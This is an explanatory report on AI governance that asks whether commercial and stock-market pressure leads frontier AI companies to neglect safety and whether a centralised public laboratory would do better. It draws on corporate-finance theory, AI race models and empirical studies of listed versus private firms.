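# Profit Incentives, AI Safety Investment and the Case for Centralised Frontier Laboratories

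## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Nearly all are companies, and they need very large amounts of outside funding. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). It had also signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. In the prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic warned investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks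 to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly.

A company under heavy pressure to earn money is also, by its own account, building something dangerous. People who work on AI governance disagree about how to respond. Some think that commercial motives, perhaps backed by law, will produce enough safety work. Others want to move frontier development from several companies into a central laboratory, meaning a single publicly governed institution. The best-known version is called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states jointly funds and governs.

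### Two separate claims

The argument for a central, public laboratory combines two claims that are often presented as one. The first is that commercial pressure makes AI companies neglect safety (the neglect claim). The second is that a central laboratory would do better (the laboratory claim).

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) is a current statement of the neglect claim. In it, legal experts warn that the demands of being a public company may cloud decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying the release of a risky model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School explains that a safety decision that is bad for profits moves the stock price, which gives investors a reason to press the company. Employees have a reason too, since Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares. Anthropic had been listed for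 two days when the article appeared, so the experts were describing an incentive whose effects they could not yet observe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, however, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

The neglect claim can be true even if everyone at these companies cares about safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the rivalry between the major developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said this was bad. A person can sincerely believe this and keep racing, because stopping alone would give someone else the lead.

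Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues for the laboratory claim in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He proposes that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian AI project, and gives three reasons. First, the risks fall on everybody, so the project should answer to everybody, which neither a company driven by profit nor a government pursuing its national interest does. Second, the best safety and security experts work in many organisations, and each currently helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. Third, a project far ahead of all others could take its time when a safety problem came up, whereas companies at similar levels of capability cannot.

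Profit comes into only the first of these reasons, and even there Brundage objects just as much to a self-interested government. This is why the claims come apart. Someone can accept the neglect claim in full and still reject the laboratory claim, and there are at least three respectable ways to do so:

- Rules might repair the incentive more cheaply. If the law obliges every company to run the same tests before release, no company loses ground by running them.
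- The hurry may come mostly from rivalry between states. An American government laboratory would have no shareholders and would still have China to worry about.
- A single laboratory would have faults of its own. It might be slow, or secretive, or too powerful for anyone to correct.

Conversely, a person could believe that every company is conscientiously doing its best and still favour pooling, because the best security engineer in the world can work in only one place at a time.

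The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the neglect claim requires comparing what companies do with what would be best for everyone their products affect. Testing the laboratory claim requires comparing companies with another real institution, which would have its own budget fights, ambitious managers and political overseers. Proof that companies fall short of the ideal does not show whether that institution would come closer to it.

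### Three kinds of safety investment

Safety investment here means the money, computing power and staff time a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the harm an AI system may do. Arguments about whether companies "invest in safety" tend to go wrong because the phrase covers at least three things, and a profit-seeking company has very different reasons to invest in each.

Customers pay for some safety directly, mainly reliability and data security. This report calls this customer-paid safety. For example, a bank that lets an AI agent edit its software will pay more for one that reliably avoids deleting records or leaking passwords. Companies that sell to businesses have particular reason to provide this kind of safety, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, attributes Anthropic's commercial lead at that time largely to its early focus on business customers.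 But the demand has limits, and Axios also notes that some business customers were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

Other safety work mainly protects people who are not customers. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and tests for catastrophic misuse, such as checking whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. An accounting firm that uses a model to summarise invoices gets almost nothing from the weapons test. If the test prevents an attack, the benefit goes to the potential victims, who paid the developer nothing. Such work is public-good safety, in the economist's sense that nobody can charge for the benefit or confine it to those who paid. It sometimes reduces sales. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic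 promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become much more circumspect about dangerous questions, and she wondered whether the companies would rethink this as they face Chinese models that answer anything.

Accepted delay is the hardest to see in a budget. A developer that holds back a model, or puts off training one, may spend nothing extra but still lose a lot of revenue and fall behind its competitors. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage appears in a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September,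 in which Amodei had called for slower development. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no incident had forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is half of that lead.

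Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. With pacing, unlike the other kinds of safety investment, a company's losses depend on what its rivals do. If a company delays by six weeks and its rivals do not, it loses six weeks of its lead. If every company delays by six weeks, their order does not change, and each loses only the income it would have earned sooner.

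These categories overlap. Guarding model weights against theft protects the developer's most valuable property, and it also protects the public from what thieves might do with them. A spectacular accident would hurt sales, so a company has some selfish reason to do public-good safety too. But the distinction matters for reading the evidence, because a company with a large safety budget might spend it on reliability and neglect everything its customers cannot notice. Kreps says the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Under this division, that point comes early for public-good safety and for delay, and late or never for safety that customers want anyway.

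### Who the developers are and who owns them

In December 2026 the leading American AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Three of the five have gone public, or prepared to, within the past year.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board.

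OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, and it remains private. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept control of the board and about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had postponed the plan. The latest report, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), gives no source for its new date, but Ortutay also wrote in November that OpenAI would not go public until 2027. The company still depends on private investors. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a private round in early November, and according to EconoTimes, OpenAI had to lower both the sum it sought and the valuation because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

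Google, now part of the listed company Alphabet, went public in 2004, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2012. Both pay for AI largely out of advertising income. The founders of both hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders can sell but cannot outvote them. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised about $75 billion. The market valued SpaceX at about $1.9 trillion in mid-November.

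The leading Chinese developers are companies too. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Zhipu had earlier raised money from several Chinese cities' investment funds. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

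Investor pressure affects these companies differently. Google can pay for a six-week delay out of its advertising business. Ortutay reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more money than they have made, so each depends on people continuing to believe in its future.

### How much to centralise

"Central laboratory" can mean something quite modest or very drastic. Its meanings can be sorted into four degrees, ordered by how much each would take away from the companies.

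1. Shared computing power for academics. A government buys or rents chips and lets university researchers use them, as the United States began to do on a small scale in 2024 with its National AI Research Resource. Companies carry on exactly as before, and outsiders become better able to study safety.
2. A joint safety institute. Several states, or states and companies together, pay for alignment research and for testing in one place and share the results. The institute supplies public-good safety that no company has much reason to pay for. It does not build frontier products of its own, and it cannot make a company wait.
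3. A public laboratory that competes with companies. It trains frontier models itself, on public money, while the private developers continue. Its staff need not please investors, but they do have rivals.
4. An exclusive project. The state or states behind the laboratory forbid frontier development by anyone else.

Brundage's reasons apply at different points on this scale. Pooling scattered experts could begin with a joint institute. The breathing space he hopes for would require either an exclusive project or a public laboratory so far ahead that a rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. A public laboratory level with the companies would just be another competitor. Brundage's definition leaves many questions open, and he lists among them whether the project would replace existing developers or work beside them.

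Public ownership is a separate matter. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies, Axios reported. That would change who collects the profits, but the companies could go on competing just as hard. Conversely, if the developers merged into one private monopoly, the race between them would end but the profit motive would remain.

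Roughly five camps have formed around these choices. Supporters of a race to the top hope that one developer's good safety practice will push its rivals to match it. Amodei takes this position in his September essay, which describes Anthropic's "middle way" of building carefully while succeeding commercially. Supporters of regulated private firms would leave development to companies and make safety work a legal duty. Supporters of a national project want one government, usually the American one, to run frontier development itself, an idea commonly called a "Manhattan Project for AI". Supporters of an international project, Brundage among them, want several states to share both the laboratory and control of it. Supporters of prohibition want states to ban everyone, including public laboratories, from building AI beyond some level of capability, at least until researchers know how to make it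 safe.

People can belong to more than one camp. Amodei, for example, hopes for a race to the top and also asks for regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges the weak point of this programme, which is the slowness of political institutions. He compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello, while AI models went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

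Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position closer to prohibition. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic rules will probably not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. But if China proved determined to race whatever terms it was offered, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

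## Why would a profit-seeking developer spend too little on safety?

Cost does not explain why a company would do too little safety work, since companies routinely pay for things that bring in no money this year, such as basic research or data centres that will take years to fill. Economic theory offers four better explanations: managers may worry too much about today's share price, they may reward whatever is easy to measure, the harm may fall on other people, and a rival may get ahead. People blame all four problems on "the profit motive", but each calls for a different remedy.

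### Short-termism

Short-termism means giving up larger later gains for smaller early ones. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on safety work now and save $1.5 billion five years later by not having to withdraw a faulty model. To compare the two sums, it needs a discount rate, the yearly return it could earn by investing the money elsewhere. At 5%, the saving is worth 1.5 / 1.05⁵, or $1.18 billion today, so the work is worth funding. At 10%, the saving is worth only $0.93 billion, and the company would do better to invest the money elsewhere. The developer breaks even at a rate of about 8.4%.

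Refusing an investment at a required return of 10% is reasonable if shareholders can earn 10% on something equally risky, but it is short-termism if they would accept 5% and managers still require 10%. It is unclear why managers would do that, since investors who understand a company should pay more for its shares when it invests well. The economist Michael Jensen therefore concluded that managers who care about the share price will look after the long term.

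*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why managers might sacrifice future profit to raise this year's. In its model, a company's annual profit depends partly on its lasting strength and partly on luck. Investors cannot tell the two apart, so they use reported profit to predict future profit. Managers can secretly raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients. They care about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some of their own shares, or because the company must issue new ones or faces a possible takeover.

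Investors know that managers pad the figures, so they work out by how much and deduct it. Managers pad anyway. If investors assume that every company has padded its profit by $10 million, a manager who honestly reports $100 million will look like one who earned $90 million, and the share price will suffer. If investors assumed no padding, they would believe a manager who padded. Managers do better by padding in either case, just as each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma does better by betraying the other. Every company ends up poorer as a result, even though investors aren't deceived.

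The model also gives the size of the distortion. Managers keep borrowing until one more dollar of profit today costs next year's profit

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πa / r) dollars,

where r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at the current price, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that investors give to this year's profit when they predict later years. If π is zero, the formula shrinks to 1 + r, which is the right answer for shareholders. Now take r = 5%, π = 1% and a = 0.2. The formula gives 1.103, so managers will reject any hidden one-year investment that returns less than 10.3%. So small a π has this much effect because investors treat a good year as a sign of all the years to come. With these numbers, an extra dollar of reported profit adds four dollars to what they will pay for the company.

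The distortion affects only spending that outsiders cannot see. Safety work is more exposed than most investment because the researcher hours and chips used to look for dangerous behaviour in a model are recorded under general research or operating costs, whereas a new data centre shows up in the accounts. A common reply is that the market rewards long-term thinking. Jensen drew this conclusion from John McConnell and Chris Muscarella's 1985 finding that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. But outsiders can see announced investments, and Stein pointed out that managers who demand too high a return will announce only excellent projects, so prices would rise even if managers were short-termist.

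In Stein's model, the pressure to pad current profits should be weaker at young companies, because their current profits say little about their future (a is close to zero). Stein mentions the biotechnology company Genentech, which had a high share price while it invested heavily and lost money. Anthropic and OpenAI look similar. But investors who ignore profit must judge a company by some other measure, and managers can pad that too. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied companies that choose between growing fast and earning good margins while stock-market investors shift their attention from one to the other. A developer whose investors watch revenue growth has little reason to pad its profits but a strong reason to release a model early.

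In Stein's model, companies with their own cash, such as Google, can ignore the share price more safely than companies that must soon sell new shares. But impatient traders are not necessarily a problem. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains, a trader who sells next month still profits from a good ten-year investment if the share price rises when news of it comes out.

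### Rewarding what can be measured

A developer's board can check revenue, user numbers and benchmark scores every week, but not the probability that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

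In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides a limited amount of attention between two tasks and will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. The employer can measure only one of the tasks. If the employer offers even a small bonus for it, the employee earns more by giving it all their attention, and so abandons the other. When the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the job is worthless without it, the best contract contains no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely promise builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. A builder rushing to earn the bonus would neglect the details that nobody can write into a contract.

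Safety is harder to measure than teaching, because even the results are weak evidence of it. Suppose a careful developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs 2%. The careful one has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the careless one 90%, so after five clean years the board has learned almost nothing about which kind of company it has. Even over fifty years the chances are 61% and 36%, so a clean record would still be only weak evidence that the company was careful.

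Staff who hold shares in their AI company in effect earn a bonus for whatever raises the share price. The theory predicts that they will gradually shift their attention towards those things, even if no manager orders a cut in safety work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the unmeasurable ones for fixed pay. A separate safety team on fixed pay would fit this advice. But whoever decides how many chips the safety team gets is responsible for both kinds of task, and still has the full incentive to favour the measurable ones.

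If doing one task makes the other easier, however, a bonus for the measurable task increases effort on both. Some AI safety work is like this. Training a model to follow instructions reliably helps to sell it and may also make it easier to control. The theory therefore predicts neglect mainly of safety work that is a public good.

### Harm that falls on other people

A profit-seeking developer can spend too little on safety because much of the benefit is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can spend $20 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. Society gains 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the price. But the company cannot lose more than it has. Even if the courts would take everything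 it owns, it gains at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so it declines because that is only half the price.

This calculation involves no discount rate, so the precaution would leave the owners $10 billion worse off even if they planned to keep their shares for a century. A short-termist company turns down spending that would make its own shareholders richer, which gives patient, well-informed shareholders good reason to intervene. In this example, patient shareholders would support the company's decision because the spending would make them poorer. Longer investor horizons can therefore correct short-termism, but they don't change the size of an externality.

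A company can lose no more than its assets, a limit that lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) gave the problem its standard form in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can pay only $30,000, and so treats the accident as a $30,000 one. More generally, let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)L. A company with assets y, smaller than L, will instead minimise x + p(x)y, and so spend too little on care.

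The cap on a company's losses distorts two decisions. Shavell describes an electricity company with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may invest too little in the plant's safety, and it may also build a plant that should not be built. A frontier developer likewise decides how carefully to train its next model and whether to train it at all. Even if the developer tests the model thoroughly, training it could still be wrong from society's point of view.

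*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this analysis to frontier AI and reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Below the cap, liability may also affect safety investment less than one would expect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which a developer made liable for accidents charges its business customers more and invests no more in safety than before.

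### Racing

So far this section has considered a company without competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI expresses concern in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who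 wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ / (en). As the number of teams grows, each team therefore cuts safety more, because it is less likely to win and so less likely to be the team whose safety level matters.

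This table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Nobody knows what µ or e would be for real companies, so these figures are not forecasts. In the model, halving the enmity e between five teams that know nothing about each other lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

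Surprisingly, the table shows that disaster is more likely when teams know more. A team that knows nothing has to assume its chances of winning are average, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones realise that they can win only by taking risks with safety. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams.

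Adding teams can reduce risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team will win. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk calculated from the formulas is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

Later models have qualified these results. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the contest in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model concerns two states, but the mathematics would also apply to two companies. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners improves a side's chance of winning only slightly, so both sides stay fairly safe. If each side's position is public, rivals may discover that they are nearly level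 and cut their precautions, or that they are far apart and compete less. In their model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Helping the weaker developer can backfire if close competition is what makes developers neglect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied subsidies for computing power. They found that a large enough subsidy to one developer could make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low, because that developer could be careful and still win. But where safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that brought rivals closer together set off a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because the others may. Even a subsidy to the developer that took safety somewhat more seriously often made things worse. The finding about large subsidies assumes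 that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better AI were worth more, a developer far ahead would still have a reason to hurry.

The theory is less clear about which competitor cuts corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that falling behind led players to develop less safely. However, the experiment was short, and its main findings came from analyses not planned in advance. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment left out the externality.

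*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much of developers' hurry comes from racing, and how much from impatience or from ignoring other people's losses. In its model, three developers go through a period in which AI does more and more of the work of AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. That payoff excludes harm to the public, so the companies lose badly from racing even by their own selfish standards.

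Gan then calculates that, at the assumed racing speed, a developer would accept a month's delay only if it removed at least 8.3% of danger, measured as cumulative hazard. Impatience accounts for only 0.75 percentage points of this, even after allowing for each developer ignoring the two thirds of the hazard that falls on its rivals. The rest must come from the desire to beat the others to the prize, so perfectly patient investors would remove less than a tenth of the pressure.

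These numbers are only as reliable as their inputs. Gan assumed how fast developers race and fitted the strength of the contest to match. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The split also depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the extra risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest explains 44%, still much more than impatience does.

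### When a selfish company would be careful

A valuable company has much to lose, which is probably the best reason to doubt that it would severely neglect safety. In Shavell's model, companies with very few assets take no care, and beyond that point care increases with assets. The company that refused the $20 billion precaution would break even on it if the company were worth $2 trillion. At Anthropic's flotation price of $1.5 trillion, the precaution would be worth up to $15 billion, which is not far short of its cost.

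But the protection is incomplete. Suppose a second precaution also costs $20 billion and cuts the risk by half a percentage point. It would be worth $50 billion to society but at most $10 billion to the $2 trillion company, so the company would take only the first precaution. The protection can also shrink quickly, because most of an AI company's value consists of expected future profits. If investors lost confidence and the company's value fell to $250 billion, the first precaution would be worth only $2.5 billion to the owners, and the company would be under more pressure to cut costs.

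A shared danger can also hold rivals back without any law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds this knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is a race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are possible, so the firms may race simply because each expects the other to.

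Their formulas give a rough threshold. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge grows half as fast as capability can. Then pacing together pays better than racing together once racing carries a disaster risk of about 5% a year. This counts only the firms' own lost profits, so any concern for the rest of the world would make pacing easier.

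Patience helps here because a lower discount rate makes pacing easier to sustain. It matters more than in Gan's model because these firms can speed up when a rival does, whereas Gan's developers choose one speed and stick to it. A patient firm cares more about the profits it would lose in the resulting race. Longer horizons can therefore do some good beyond correcting short-termism, provided that firms can see and respond to what their rivals do.

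Secrecy undermines this restraint. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, which is more like the repeated game, although much of their most advanced work stays inside the company.

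All this restraint depends on how dangerous executives believe racing is. With the numbers above, two companies whose leaders put the annual risk from racing at 10% would both gain from slowing down together. If the leaders put it at 1%, both companies would expect to earn more by racing, however patient their shareholders were.

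## Does stock-market pressure make companies neglect the long term and safety?

If managers sacrifice future profit to please today's shareholders, listed companies should behave differently from similar unlisted ones, and differently again when they are about to miss a profit target. Economists have tested both predictions in industries other than AI. Most of the studies find some effect, but it is less consistent than critics of Wall Street usually suggest.

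### What finance chiefs admit to

Analysts at banks and brokers forecast each listed company's quarterly earnings per share, and their consensus forecast becomes a target for the company. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance executives at 401 companies what they would do if they were about to miss the target. About 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this lost the company a little value. Only 8% would change an accounting assumption, which is legal and doesn't affect the company's operations.

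The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so shareholders would gain from it. If the project left earnings exactly on target, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it made the company miss its target by ten cents a share, the chance fell to 59%, and at technology companies it was 51%. Bonuses had little influence. Executives talked instead about the share price and their own reputations, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

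Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and what people tell a survey may differ from what they do. A bigger problem for the stock-market explanation is that the 46 unlisted companies gave much the same answers. They put the chance of accepting the project that caused a miss at 63%, hardly more than listed companies did, although an unlisted company normally has no analysts' forecasts to meet. Perhaps their executives were imagining themselves in the survey's scenario. But unlisted companies also worried far more than listed ones about breaking loan conditions, so some of the pressure to report good figures probably comes from lenders.

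### Companies on and off the stock market

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) matched 2,595 listed American companies with 1,476 unlisted ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. Unlisted companies increased their buildings and equipment by 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for listed companies. Unlisted companies also responded more to new opportunities. When their sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, compared with 0.3% for listed companies.

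This could mean that the owners of unlisted companies invest too much. To check, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly share prices in each industry react to earnings news. Listed and unlisted companies responded equally to investment opportunities in industries where prices hardly react, and the gap between them was wider in industries where prices react more strongly. We would expect this pattern if managers were protecting the share price, but not if owners were overinvesting to build empires.

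Asker and colleagues assume that investors see exactly how much a company invests but don't know how much it should invest. Managers in their model still invest too little, so the theory, unlike Stein's, does not depend on hidden spending. This matters for safety because an AI developer could publish its exact safety budget and still spend too little, as few outsiders could tell whether the budget was enough.

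However, most of the listed companies in the matched sample were small, and the largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities even more than unlisted ones did. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are far closer in size to that top tenth. The data also left out research and development (R&D), where much of a developer's safety work would appear.

The evidence on R&D, however, suggests that listed companies invest more for the long term than unlisted ones. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used tax returns representing all American corporations. They found that the two groups invested about equally in physical capital, but that listed companies spent roughly 50% more on R&D relative to their assets. Pressure over earnings reduced this lead but did not erase it. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman,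 Kawano and colleagues, 2018), also found that companies devoted a larger share of their investment to R&D after listing and a smaller share after leaving the stock market.

A large research budget can still go to unambitious research. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied what happens to a company's inventions after it lists by comparing companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing the same company before and after listing would be misleading, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and their later work tends to look disappointing by comparison.

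Companies that withdraw may be weaker, so Bernstein needed a factor that affected whether companies withdrew but was unrelated to their quality. Bernstein used the change in the Nasdaq index in the two months after a company filed. If the index falls in that period, the company is more likely to call off the listing, but the fall should not otherwise affect how inventive the company is over the next five years. As a check, Bernstein looked at two-month movements when no listing was at stake, and these did not predict later innovation.

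Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study of nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Listing did not change the number of patents a company produced, but it reduced their novelty, measured by how often later patents cite them, by about 40%. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave if their company listed, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The newly listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

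Fear of shareholders is one possible reason. Another is that a company with more capital may sensibly turn from inventing things to selling them. But Bernstein did find a larger drop where the chief executive did not also chair the board, and so had less protection from investors. In *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, Gao, Hsu and Li (2018) found that listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge than private companies' did, and concluded that shorter investment horizons were a key reason.

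### Injuries at work

None of this concerns safety directly. The best evidence that does comes from injuries to employees, which American companies must record.

Companies that narrowly meet analysts' forecasts have often strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared such companies with those that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably, using injury records from 2002 to 2011 for individual factories and shops at 868 companies. Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that narrowly met the forecast. OHS Insider, a trade publication, described this as one in 24 workers injured, compared with one in 27 at the others.

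The excess injuries went together with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which could include training and supervision. Injury rates were lower at companies that went well past their forecasts. This makes it less likely that a boom in orders raised both profits and injuries without anybody neglecting safety, because a boom should have put many companies in that group. The pressure also did less harm where injuries were expensive for the company. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

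Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied listed American companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007, taking them off the stock market. Such funds usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and hope to sell them later at a profit. The researchers followed the companies' workplaces and compared each with up to five similar ones in the same industry. Annual injuries fell by 11% to 15%. The fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

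Manipulated injury records cannot easily explain the fall in injuries, because government inspectors on surprise visits also found fewer violations. The probability of a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often, as one would expect if market pressure had been causing injuries. Cohn and colleagues nevertheless call that explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed also described closer monitoring under the new owners, which could reduce injuries whatever the owners' time horizon.

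Private equity funds seek profit, so if injuries fell under their ownership, removing the profit motive cannot be the cause. The study supports the claim that some profit-seeking owners look after safety better than stock-market investors do, but it does not justify arguing for a nonprofit laboratory.

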